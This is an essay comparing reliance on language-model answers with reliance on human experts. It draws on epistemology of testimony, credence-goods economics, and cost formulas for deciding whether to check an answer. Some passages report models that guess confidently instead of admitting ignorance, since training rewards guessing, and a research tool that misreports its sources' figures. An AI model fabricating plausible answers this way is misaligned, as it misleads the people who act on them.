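# Relying on a language model's answers compared with relying on a human expert

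## The argument that an answer you cannot check is useless

People ask assistants built on language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about medicine, law, tax, history and household repairs, often because they do not know the answer and have no quick way to find it. Some of the answers are wrong, and since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have disagreed about whether it makes sense to act on answers they cannot check. One common view is that it does not, because a person who cannot check an answer can only believe it blindly or ignore it. But the same person probably acts on the advice of doctors, lawyers and mechanics, whose work is just as hard for an outsider to check. Anyone who holds this view about models therefore has to explain why experts are different.

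Relying on an answer means acting on it as if it were true, whatever one feels about its source. Suppose a tenant asks a model how long her landlord has to return a deposit, and it answers thirty days. If she waits thirty days and then sends a formal demand, she has relied on the answer. Trust is her willingness to rely on the source without checking. In a stronger sense, common in philosophy, trust also includes holding the source responsible, as she might hold a lawyer responsible for giving her the wrong date. *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses a similarly strong sense, in which trusting people means judging them competent, sincere and likely to take care of the relationship if something goes wrong. The article argues that machines cannot care about anyone, so people use them in a "low-trust mode", for transactions, and need to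 know the conditions under which the machines work.

The verification cost of the tenant's answer is the time, money and skill needed to find out whether thirty days is right. Checking might take half an hour with the statute, if she knows which one applies and can read it. Otherwise, she might have to pay a lawyer. A source's error rate is the share of its answers to a given kind of question that are wrong. A model's error rate on deposit rules in her state would help her, but its average over everything people ask it would help her very little.

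A language model can give a wrong answer in good prose because it is trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. To answer a question, it computes a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats. Nothing in this basic procedure compares the finished sentence with the facts. Many answers are right because true sentences are often likely ones, but where the training text offers little guidance, a sentence with the wrong number can be just as likely and just as fluent. Such plausible falsehoods are commonly called hallucinations. Developers could train a model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual training and evaluation methods reward guessing instead. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with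 a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model tuned to score well on such tests will guess.

### The steps, and two people who took them

From these facts the argument runs as follows.

1. The model is sometimes wrong.
2. Its wrong answers look like its right ones.
3. Only someone who could have found the answer unaided can tell them apart.
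4. Everyone else must therefore believe the model blindly or do without it.

The argument still partly applies to people who can tell right answers from wrong ones, since they have the least need to ask. *hmijail's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the argument bluntly about writers who pass on a model's claims without checking them. It concludes that such a claim is "useless" and that readers have little reason to care about the reasoning of an author who could not be bothered to check it.

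The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the argument in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had defined bullshit as speech meant to persuade without regard for whether it is true, and they thought ChatGPT fitted that definition better than anything before it. Their reason was that it had been trained to produce plausible text, with no source of truth in the training. When they asked it basic questions about information security, most of the answers sounded right but were wrong. They warned that users could not spot an error unless they already knew the answer.

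The best support for the argument's second step comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions for points. Users had posted thousands of incorrect answers generated with ChatGPT. Because these were written in the style of good answers, experts had to read each one before the site could remove it, and within a week the company banned ChatGPT answers. Readers had been using the form of a text as a rough guide to its quality, and it was no longer reliable. However, the case concerns only style, and some other sign might still separate good answers from bad.

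Narayanan and Kapoor did not think the models useless. They listed three kinds of task that escape the problem:

- tasks where the user can easily check the answer, such as finding a bug in a program;
- tasks where truth does not matter, such as writing fiction;
- tasks for which part of the training text acts as a source of truth, such as translation, since the web holds many pages in several languages.

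Some answers are easier to check than others. A programmer who has spent an hour looking for a bug can usually confirm it within a minute once someone points to the line. New code is harder to check, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that checking generated code for bugs would always be quicker than writing the code by hand. They cited research in which Copilot, a programming assistant, produced insecure code 40% of the time, but noted that the researchers had not compared this with the rate for human programmers.

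Translation is on the list even though a traveller who asks a model to put a sentence into Vietnamese usually cannot read the result. By the numbered steps, she would have to believe it blindly or do without. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this use because there is a general reason to expect translations to be right. The exception is sensible, but it narrows the argument. If a reason to expect a low error rate on a kind of task can justify relying on an unchecked answer, the argument covers only the unchecked answers for which nobody has such a reason.

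### Evans's table

In February 2025 the technology analyst Benedict Evans made a version of this argument in *The Deep Research problem*, based on the effort of checking. OpenAI had just released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a long report with references. Evans compiles data for a living and wanted to know whether the tool could do some of that work. He tested it using the sample report on OpenAI's product page, which covered smartphones, a market he knows well. The report included a table that appeared to save hours of work, showing the market shares of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, and its rival Android in various countries.

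Evans first checked the report's sources, Statcounter and Statista. Statcounter measures web traffic, and iPhone owners use their phones more than other people do, so its figures overstate the iPhone's share of phones. Statista mostly republishes other firms' data. Evans thought choosing these two was the sort of mistake one corrects in an intern. He then traced the figures for one row, Japan. Statcounter had not shown the report's 69% for iOS in more than a year. After some trouble, he traced Statista's number to the research firm Kantar Worldpanel, and it was nearly the reverse of the report's.

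| Source of the figure for Japan | iOS | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research's sample report | 69% | 31% |
| Kantar Worldpanel, the firm behind Statista's figure | 36% | 63% |
| Survey by a Japanese regulator | about 47% | about 53% |

Evans separates the question of whether the report matches its sources from the question of whether the sources are right. A reader can answer only the first by opening the cited page. To answer the second, Evans had to know that a regulator's survey existed and to be suspicious of Kantar's numbers, which swing by as much as 20 percentage points from month to month, although the mix of phones in use cannot change that fast. If the regulator's survey is the best of the three, the report was 22 points too high, and an accurate copy of Kantar's figure would still have been 11 points too low. Part of the problem was therefore in the published sources, and the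 model added an error that a careful intern would not have made.

If the table contains mistakes, Evans writes, "it doesn't matter how many there are - I can't trust it." He reasons that a reader who knows that some figures are wrong, but not which ones, has to check them all, which takes as long as compiling the table from scratch. He expected people to reply that the models would improve, but he thought this missed the point, because a table that goes from 85% right to 91% right still needs the same complete check. Only a table that is always right would spare him the work, and that would take a different kind of system, which he was not sure anyone could build.

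This argument is persuasive for Evans's job, where every figure goes to a client, but less so for other uses of the same table. If one figure in twenty is wrong and nobody knows which, each figure still has a 95% chance of being right. A developer who only wants to know whether an app for Japan needs an Android version could have used the faulty row, since 31% and 53% lead to the same decision. How many errors a person can accept depends on what the answer is for and how much harm a mistake would do.

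Evans also gives a counterexample to the claim that checking always uses up the time saved. He says that if he were asked for a twenty-page report on a subject he knows deeply, he could use the tool to cut a couple of days' work to a couple of hours and fix all the mistakes himself. An expert reading a draft can move quickly through what is plainly right and slow down at what looks odd, but can't do this with a table of unfamiliar numbers. So the time an expert saves depends a great deal on the form of the answer. Evans's general conclusion is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, that the best uses are those where errors do not matter or are easy to see.

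The examples in both pieces are dated. The ChatGPT of December 2022 answered without searching the web, and Evans was looking at a sample from its first weeks. Models have become far more accurate since, and neither piece gives the error rate of a current one. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that people would soon use chatbots for learning or in place of a search engine, and both uses are now common. The argument holds up better than the examples, because it requires only that some answers are wrong and that the user cannot tell which. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that progress might make the problem worse, because the models were becoming more convincing as fast as they were becoming more accurate.

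### Weighing an answer like a colleague's

In a 2025 argument on the online forum LessWrong, one member said that much of what they knew about miscellaneous facts came from asking models, and that they did not verify most of it. Accused of recklessness, the member replied that they gave a model's statement somewhat less weight than a colleague's, and that nobody double-checks every conversation with a colleague.

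An answer is evidence, which can make a claim more probable without making it certain. Suppose the tenant initially thinks the landlord is equally likely to have twenty-one days or thirty. If the model picks the right one of the two nine times in ten, she should be 90% confident of thirty after it answers "thirty". Believing the model blindly would put her at 100% and ignoring it would leave her at 50%, but the evidence supports neither. The LessWrong member also sometimes asked several models. If a second model had the same accuracy and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, its agreement would take her to about 99%. Agreement adds much less if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. A critic in the discussion made a similar objection, that consulting another system with similar flaws is not fact-checking.

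The participants' experiences differed. One was setting up a recording studio with a model's help and guessed that it invented menus and settings about half the time. The participant still found it more useful than a search engine, because a photograph of the actual screen exposed each mistake at once. The member who had compared models to colleagues said that they may invent details but seldom the general picture of a field. Another participant had relied on models for a research project in February 2025 and, after reading further without them, concluded that it was the general picture that was wrong. These are anecdotes, and nobody in the discussion had counted errors, but they make it hard to believe that an unchecked answer is always worthless, or that feeling one understands a subject is a reliable sign that one does.

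The strongest reply to the comparison with a colleague is that people are more willing to say when they don't know. TsviBT writes in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) that people asked about crop rotation or seventeenth-century Spain will generally say they don't know, unless they have some special reason to appear knowledgeable. Models do this much less in TsviBT's experience, which came mainly from questions about reproductive biology. Suppose a colleague answers 40 of 100 questions, declines the rest, and gets 38 right, while a model answers all 100 and gets 85 right. The model gives more than twice as many correct answers, but each of its answers is only 85% likely to be right, compared with 95% for the colleague's. People are used to treating willingness to answer as a sign of knowledge, so they will overrate a source that nearly always answers. Kalai and colleagues give a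 reason to expect this habit in models, though different training could change it. The LessWrong member who defended relying on models thought the newest ones already made up far less than those of a few months before.

TsviBT's broader complaint is about testimony, meaning an assertion that a person offers others to believe on their word. People who assert something stake a little of their reputation on it, and others can question them and remember how they did. On this view, nobody stands behind a model's text in that way. Yet TsviBT also grants that most of what people tell one another is fairly hard to very hard to verify independently. If so, people who learn from others are normally unable to check what they are told.

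Doctors sometimes make mistaken diagnoses and deliver them in much the same voice as correct ones, and a patient without medical training cannot tell the two apart. Most patients go by things such as a doctor's qualifications or a second opinion, rather than deciding they must choose between blind faith and no treatment. It is an open question how much of this applies to a language model. But as it stands, the argument implies that the doctor's answer is useless to the patient, just as it does for the tenant, so at least one of its steps claims too much.

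The argument makes three assumptions that can be tested. The first is that checking is all or nothing, so a person who could not have produced an answer cannot test any part of it. The second is that only checking counts as evidence of reliability, so the kind of question and the source's record on similar questions do not count. The third is that no error is tolerable, so for someone who cannot tell which answers are wrong, a source that is wrong once in a thousand answers is as useless as one that is wrong half the time.

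## How people choose a human expert whose work they cannot judge

Long before language models existed, people had to rely on work they could not judge. In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Modern philosophers have asked what an ordinary person's belief in an expert is based on, and whether that belief is reasonable if the person has not seen the expert's evidence.

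### Good reasons without the evidence

The philosopher John Hardwig opens *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with some beliefs he held without having seen the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat was a premature ventricular contraction. With enough time and training, he might have gathered the evidence for one of them, but not for everything he believed.

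Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe an expert whose work one cannot judge, because a person can have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons. A patient who cannot read a heart trace may know that the cardiologist trained for years and examined the trace carefully. These facts about the cardiologist, rather than the heart, give the patient grounds for accepting the diagnosis. If they did not, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more, which Hardwig finds absurd. He also thinks that people who tried to work everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than the experts', so it is sometimes rational not to think for oneself. A layperson can raise an objection, but has to let the expert judge whether it is a good one.

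Scientists also rely on experts whose work they cannot judge. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists collected the data, and five groups then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. None of them could have done the experiment alone, or made the changes to theory that its results might require. If an answer were useless whenever its user could not check it, this paper would be useless even to its own authors.

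Hardwig holds that the patient's reasons for trusting the cardiologist are not evidence about her heart, because learning that a cardiologist made the diagnosis does not strengthen the case for it. Almassi (2007) disagrees in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, arguing that laypeople do have evidence when they believe an expert. The dispute matters little to someone deciding what to do. Either way, the patient should be more confident in the diagnosis once she learns who made it, even though the facts about her heart have not changed.

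A bigger gap in Hardwig's account is how the patient knows that the cardiologist is any good. Hardwig admits that a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. The patient could ask other doctors about the local cardiologists, but then she would be relying on those doctors. If the best experts disagree, Hardwig thinks a layperson can only suspend judgment or choose on a nonrational basis. He is sure that a patient with conflicting medical opinions should not research the problem and diagnose herself, but he does not say how she should choose between the opinions.

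### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks Hardwig went too far in calling a layperson's trust in experts blind. A novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but may have other reasons to think that one expert is more likely to be right than another. Goldman lists five sources of such reasons: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

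Suppose a woman has had pain down one leg for two months from a slipped disc. One surgeon, Dr Shah, advises an operation now. Another, Dr Berg, advises three months of exercises, and an operation only if the pain persists. She has to choose between their recommendations even though she cannot read the scan.

She could start with the surgeons' arguments. Many of their statements will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone with the right training can tell whether they are true. But she can notice whether each surgeon answers the other's points. If Shah has a reply to every point of Berg's, and Berg has none to Shah's, that is some evidence that Shah knows more about the question, even if the patient cannot tell whether any reply is correct. It is weak evidence, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can sound better informed than a real expert. Goldman also mentions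 quick and smooth replies as a possible sign of mastery, but he considers them far less reliable. Patients seldom hear two surgeons debate, so she can probably do no more than take Berg's objections to her next appointment with Shah and see whether Shah has thought about them.

She could also ask a third doctor. She needs no medical knowledge to count opinions, but the value of agreement depends on how the doctors formed their opinions. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand followers would add no evidence to the guru's own opinion, although each of them is as reliable as he is.

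He proves the point with a little probability theory. Let H be the claim that she needs the operation now, and let X and Y be two doctors who both believe it. The weight of their joint opinion is the probability that both would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that both would believe it if it were false. This ratio splits into two parts:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

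The first part is the weight of X's opinion alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y always follows X, both probabilities in the second part are 1, so Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y follows X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

Suppose Shah and Berg are equally reliable and their opposing opinions cancel out, leaving the patient 50% confident that Shah is right. A third doctor then sides with Shah.

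| How the third doctor reached the opinion | Agrees if Shah is right | Agrees if Shah is wrong | Patient's new probability that Shah is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined her without knowing Shah's view | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Read Shah's letter, then looked at the scan | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Trained under Shah and always follows Shah's advice | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In all three cases the third doctor tells her the same thing. She is more likely to get a useful opinion if she doesn't tell the doctor what Shah said. Goldman adds that an expert's agreement also has value if the expert first listened to a colleague's reasons and looked hard for objections, because that expert might have caught a mistake. A novice may have grounds to expect this of scientists, who often criticise one another. But when experts divide into two camps, the bigger camp is not always more likely to be right, since its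 members may have copied one another more.

Credentials are also a kind of agreement among experts. Goldman treats a degree or professional accreditation as a report from other experts that the holder has mastered the field's methods and accepts what they regard as its basic facts. Credentials are useful to a novice because someone who could judge the surgeon has already done so, and she only needs to look up the result. But they usually certify a minimum, so they will not help her choose between Shah and Berg if both have the same ones. They also reflect any mistake that the whole field shares. Goldman points to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that there was serious scientific doubt about the expertise of mental health professionals, however many credentials they held.

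The patient may find it easier to learn about the surgeons' interests. Suppose Shah's clinic pays a fee for each operation and Berg's hospital pays a fixed salary. The patient can see, without knowing anything about spines, that Shah gains from advising surgery and Berg does not. To show that such interests matter, Goldman cites a study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs, so the gap need not come from dishonesty. Either way, a favourable report sponsored by a company is weaker evidence than it looks.

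An interest makes an opinion less reliable, but Shah may still be right about the operation. Berg's hospital could have its own motive, such as shortening a long waiting list. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do if all the experts may be biased, or if she cannot tell which of them are. He suspects that this is usually the case. Goldman worries more about bias across a whole discipline, for example when researchers habitually overstate their results to attract funding. The novice then has no unbiased expert in the field to compare them with.

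Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice who cannot judge an expert's answer when it is given can sometimes check it later. His example is the prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to see for themselves on the day. If someone makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, a novice can infer, without learning any astronomy, that this person knows something other people do not.

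Repairs work the same way. The owner of a broken air conditioner does not know what will fix it, but can feel whether the air is cold after the technician's visit. A technician who succeeds repeatedly is probably not just lucky, because there are many wrong things they could have done. People can then extend their trust from experts they have tested to others. Surgeons who have proved their skill probably train skilled surgeons, and they can also vouch for colleagues they did not train. A credential can therefore be based on track records that the patient checking it has never seen.

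Novices often cannot get an expert's track record. Goldman notes that a juror has no chance to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Even a public record can mislead. For example, a patient could draw the wrong conclusion from how many of each surgeon's last 200 patients were still in pain a year after the operation.

| Patients still in pain after a year | Shah | Berg |
|---|---|---|
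| Straightforward cases | 15 of 150 (10%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Difficult cases | 15 of 50 (30%) | 36 of 150 (24%) |
| All cases | 30 of 200 (15%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

Berg does better than Shah with both kinds of patient, and has a worse overall figure only because Berg takes on more of the difficult cases. A patient who saw only the bottom row would pick the wrong surgeon, and somebody has to know which cases are difficult to fill in the other rows.

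The figures also don't show whether she needs an operation now, which is what she most needs to know and what Shah and Berg disagree about. They cover people who had the operation, so they are evidence of how well each surgeon operates. If she has the operation and the pain goes away, she still will not know whether it would have gone away with exercises.

### Services that the buyer cannot judge even afterwards

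Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called services like this credence goods. Economists already distinguished goods by when the buyer learns about them, and Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give an example of each kind. Buyers know what petrol is like before they go to the pump, inspect clothes in the shop, and find out whether they like a wine by drinking it. With a credence good, buyers may not know what they needed even after they have bought and used it.

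The economist Winand Emons, in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, gives two examples of unnecessary work that customers cannot detect from the result. New brake shoes work just as well whether or not the old ones were faulty, and a patient feels no different for having lost a healthy appendix. A toothache does not prove that the dentist missed something either, because a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up can start to hurt later. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers keep worrying after they pay the bill, because it may have included work that nobody did or that they did not need.

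In the simplest version of this market, the seller can tell whether a customer needs a minor repair or a major one, and the customer cannot. A dishonest seller can do too little, do too much, or do the minor repair and charge for the major one. If customers expect this, they may stop buying, and then even honest sellers lose business. In theory, either of two remedies can ensure that customers get the right repair. One is liability, which here means that the seller must provide a repair that solves the problem. The seller then has no reason to do more, since extra work costs money, although the customer may still pay too much. The other is verifiability, which means that the customer can see which repair the seller did. If sellers cannot charge for work they have not done, and they make the same profit on both repairs, they gain nothing by choosing the wrong one.

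Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Liability was crucial to the market's efficiency, while verifiability had at best a minor effect. Letting sellers build a reputation also had little influence, as the theory had predicted. Competition between sellers lowered prices and led to the most trade, but it made the market more efficient only when liability was also in place.

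The results suggest that a patient gains more from a surgeon's duty to do adequate work than from an itemised bill. She benefits from that duty without understanding the operation or going to court. But liability was stronger in the experiment than it is in practice, because the rules prevented sellers from doing too little. A real patient has to show that the surgeon was negligent, which takes time, money and usually another surgeon's testimony. The duty also protects her less against a needless operation that goes well, because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

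Licensing helps at an earlier stage, by excluding some of the worst candidates before the patient chooses. A licensing board requires a minimum of training before a surgeon may treat anyone, and it can stop a surgeon from practising after serious misconduct. The experiment did not include licensing, so it did not measure how much this helps. The patient also cannot tell from a licence whether she needs the operation, though the licence does give Shah something to lose by regularly advising operations that colleagues would consider unjustified.

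### Whether a novice can use the evidence

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), the philosopher Neil Levy accepts that Goldman's five signs distinguish good experts from bad ones, but objects that only an expert can apply them properly. To weigh agreement, a novice has to know whether the experts reached their views independently enough. But scientists routinely rely on one another, and how much they should do so differs from field to field. To discount a biased expert, a novice also has to know which sources of funding distort research.

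Levy compares the novice to an expert who makes judgments outside his own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Such experts are often wrong, despite their training. A novice who decides which of two climate scientists is right is also judging a question outside her expertise, and with less training, so Levy sees no reason to expect her to do better.

The objection is strongest for the public controversies Levy mainly has in mind. In the dispute over climate change, people with a stake in the outcome have worked hard to make their side look expert by recruiting scientists with excellent credentials, including a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and setting up their own institutions and prizes. They also accuse their opponents of copying one another and chasing grant money. A novice who works carefully through Goldman's list will find evidence for both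 sides under every heading.

The patient is in an easier position, since nobody has spent years making Berg look like a surgeon. Even so, Levy is partly right about the patient too, because she could not have drawn up the table of results without help. Levy makes a similar point about mechanics. If new brake pads work, that is good evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed them. Asking friends how often they replace theirs does not settle whether the car needed new ones, because they drive different distances on different roads.

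Levy concludes that people use the signs to extend trust they already have. The patient trusts the medical school and the licensing board, so she trusts a surgeon they have approved. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions will follow the same steps just as carefully and choose the wrong expert.

This is probably how most people choose most experts, but their trust can still have a foundation. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens when astronomers predicted it, whatever institutions they trust. Levy answers that when a track record is this easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. That seems true, and it helps explain why hardly anyone argues with astronomers about eclipses. But it also means that some of the trust people now extend without thinking began with tests that ordinary people could follow.

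John Wentworth, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, reaches a conclusion like Levy's in *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020), which compares two people during a smallpox outbreak in 1774. Benjamin Jesty, an English farmer, knew that people who had caught cowpox did not get smallpox, so he infected his wife and children with cowpox, and they stayed healthy. Louis XV of France had some of the most respected doctors in Europe and died of smallpox that May. Wentworth argues that even a huge reward would not have saved the king, because he could not have distinguished Jesty from the many people selling useless cures, and his doctors would probably have warned him against Jesty.

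Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that the main obstacle to outsourcing AI safety research is the client's ignorance. Clients who do not understand a problem ask the wrong questions, cannot recognise a good expert, and may not notice when the work goes wrong. One reader objected that this argument would rule out most office work, which people hand over successfully all the time because it is very often easier to be confident that a job is right than to do it.

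Wentworth replied that this is usually not the main reason it works, at least for clients who are not experts themselves. He thinks it works mostly because the job is somewhat standardised and other experts can tell, to some extent, when one of them is doing it badly. His example was medicine, where placebos easily fool patients but other doctors have at least a rough idea of what should work. He contrasted this with the experience of his uncle, who runs a septic business and hired someone to write a simple app to track customers. The job was custom, no one who knew about software was watching, and the app was a mess.

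Other readers pointed out that the uncle could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, and gave examples of things that are hard to make but easy to judge, such as a moon landing. Wentworth accepted that his uncle had noticed the faults, but said this had not helped him find a competent developer, because he would have had to pay each candidate to build the whole app before he could judge their work. Nobody in the exchange had data on how often either explanation holds, and both are probably right about different jobs. A client can judge a job by its result if the result is visible and a failed attempt is cheap. With a credence good, the client never gets a clear result, so Wentworth's explanation is more likely.

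It also explains why the patient can reasonably trust a common operation more than an unusual one. If thousands of surgeons perform the same procedure, someone will have compared the results, and colleagues will notice a surgeon who does it strangely. She benefits from this checking without having done any of it. A new procedure that only one surgeon offers has been checked much less, so she is closer to the position of Louis XV.

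If she follows Berg's advice, she will do so without being able to tell whether it is right. But her trust is not blind. She would have gone elsewhere if the licensing board had suspended Berg, or if a doctor who had not heard either opinion had sided with Shah. Her reasons depend on medical schools, licensing boards, courts and the habits of a profession, most of which she could not inspect. Levy notes that trade once faced a similar problem. As towns grew and people moved more, buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller, and governments and trade associations gradually developed other ways to vouch for goods and credit. The institutions that vouch for surgeons developed around human professionals and do not automatically cover language models.

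## Working out whether an answer is worth checking

A patient who has a common operation benefits from checks that other surgeons have already done. People who ask a language model usually have to decide for themselves whether to check the answer, and if checking takes long enough, they might as well have done the work without the model. Simple arithmetic helps with this decision, but the user often has to guess the numbers.

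### Asking until the answer is right

In August 2025 Glyph Lefkowitz, a programmer who writes under a first name alone, proposed a way to tell whether a model saves time. Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, divides the cost of one attempt by the working time that an attempt saves on average:

(W + I + C + E) / (P × H)

The model saves time if (W + I + C + E) / (P × H) is below 1. W is the time it takes to write a prompt, I is the wait for the model, C is the time it takes to check the result, and E is the price of the attempt, converted into working time. P is the chance that an attempt produces something usable, and H is how long the task takes a person without the model. If one attempt in three succeeds, the user needs three attempts on average and spends W + I + C + E on each.

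Glyph tried the formula on a 45-minute task, with numbers chosen to favour the model. Writing the prompt takes five minutes, the model takes one, and checking takes five. Running the model costs about as much as a second of a person's time. Each attempt therefore takes about 11 minutes.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average time spent | Glyph's fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 22 minutes | 0.49 |
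| 1 in 3 | 33 minutes | 0.73 |
| 1 in 4 | 44 minutes | 0.98 |
| 1 in 5 | 55 minutes | 1.22 |

At one success in five the model wastes time, even though checking a result takes only a ninth as long as doing the task.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ratio in dollars. It divides the price of running a model once by its chance of success, and compares the result with the cost of hiring an expert. The basic formula leaves out checking, which can cost far more than running the model. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of models on professional tasks, includes checking. The experts who supplied the tasks needed 404 minutes on average, and other experts took 109 minutes to review a model's version. Reviewers preferred GPT-5's version to the expert's 39% of the time. If an expert kept asking until GPT-5 produced a version that good, the work would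 go 1.39 times as fast as without the model, which makes Glyph's fraction 0.72. With the older GPT-4o, whose version reviewers preferred only 12.5% of the time, the same method would take more than twice as long as working without the model.

These success rates are based on a strict standard, since many of GPT-5's losing versions were still usable. They are also out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes fast progress since then. Glyph's guess that P starts at 50% and goes down is therefore too pessimistic for many tasks today.

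Dividing by P is right only if each attempt has the same chance of success as the last. But when the evaluation group METR repeatedly ran GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

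Suppose the model always succeeds on a third of Glyph's 45-minute tasks, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Half of all first attempts would succeed. But after a failure, the task would be twice as likely to come from the impossible third as from the mixed third, so a second attempt would have only a one-in-six chance of success. That attempt would take 11 minutes and save 7.5 on average, so the user should stop after one failure. Glyph recommends setting a time limit before starting, which at least prevents endless attempts at a task the model cannot do.

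Glyph's fraction also leaves out the harm from errors that the user misses. Glyph says that errors slip through, and describes a junior programmer who believes a wrong answer and builds on it until a senior colleague has to fix the resulting problems. But in the fraction, every failed attempt leads to another, as if the user always noticed the failure. Glyph also has in mind a user who could do the whole job unaided, which excludes many of the people who most want an answer.

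### Accepting, checking or doing the work

An office manager wants a spreadsheet formula that splits the electricity bill among the firms in a building. She could write it herself in an hour, or she could ask a model and either use its formula straight away or check it first. Her choice depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the model's answer is right, so that 1 − p is its error rate;
- W, the cost of asking, which now includes the wait and any fee;
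- C, the verification cost;
- d, the detection rate, which is the chance that she notices an error if there is one;
- H, the cost of doing the work herself;
- L, the loss if she acts on a wrong answer.

If she accepts the answer unchecked, she pays for asking and risks the loss. Her average cost is

W + (1 − p)L

If she checks, she also pays C. When the answer is wrong, she either notices and writes the formula herself, or misses the error and suffers the loss. Her average cost is

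W + C + (1 − p)(dH + (1 − d)L)

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives (1 − p)d(L − H) − C. Checking is therefore cheaper than accepting when

C < (1 − p)d(L − H)

The right-hand side is the chance that a check finds an error, multiplied by what she saves by finding it. She saves L − H rather than L, because she still has to do the work.

Suppose asking the model takes 2 minutes, checking its answer takes 10, and it is right 90% of the time. If she sends out invoices with a wrong formula, fixing the mistake will take ten hours, or 600 minutes. The table shows her average total time in minutes. In the last row, she wants the formula only for her own rough budget, where a mistake would take her an hour to fix.

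| Detection rate | Loss from a mistake | Accept unchecked | Check | Do it herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 600 | 62 | 28.8 | 60 |
| 30% | 600 | 62 | 55.8 | 60 |
| 80% | 60 | 8 | 18 | 60 |

For the invoices, checking takes less than half as much time overall as either alternative if she catches 80% of errors. At that rate, checking would remain the fastest choice overall as long as the check itself took less than about 41 minutes. If she catches only 30%, checking saves her just four minutes compared with writing the formula herself. For the rough budget, she should use the answer unchecked. Even a one-minute check would waste time, because the hour she saved by finding a mistake would be taken up by an hour of extra work.

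If the other numbers stay the same and her check catches 80% of mistakes, she should accept the answer unchecked when a mistake would lose her less than 185 minutes, check it when the loss would be between 185 and 2,160 minutes, and do the work herself when it would be more. If her check catches only 30% of mistakes, checking is the best choice only when the loss would be between about 393 and 660 minutes. So a poor check is rarely worth making, and someone who is bad at finding mistakes should hand over work with lower stakes than someone who is good at it.

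These figures overstate the reliability of her own work, because they were calculated as if it were always right. If one in a hundred of her own formulas were wrong, the upper limit of 2,160 minutes would rise to 4,000. The figures also exclude false alarms. If she rejected one right answer in ten, the needless rewriting would add 5.4 minutes to the average time taken by checking.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse the same three choices for an employee and derive a condition of the same form. They show that a tiny difference in the ability to find errors can change which choice is best. For example, if the loss is 700 minutes, the office manager should write the formula herself if she catches 30% of errors, but use the model and check its answer if she catches 35%.

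An employee can also make a choice that is sensible for herself but bad for her employer. If a mistake would lose the office manager an hour and the firm ten hours, she will accept the answer unchecked, at an average loss to herself of 8 minutes. Counting the firm's loss, the average is 62 minutes, compared with 28.8 if she had checked. Employers and courts can narrow this gap by making the consequences of mistakes worse for the person who decides whether to check. Courts have punished lawyers for filing briefs with fake citations generated by a model, and *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) credits such penalties with keeping lawyers checking, because skipping the check is now worse for them than doing it.

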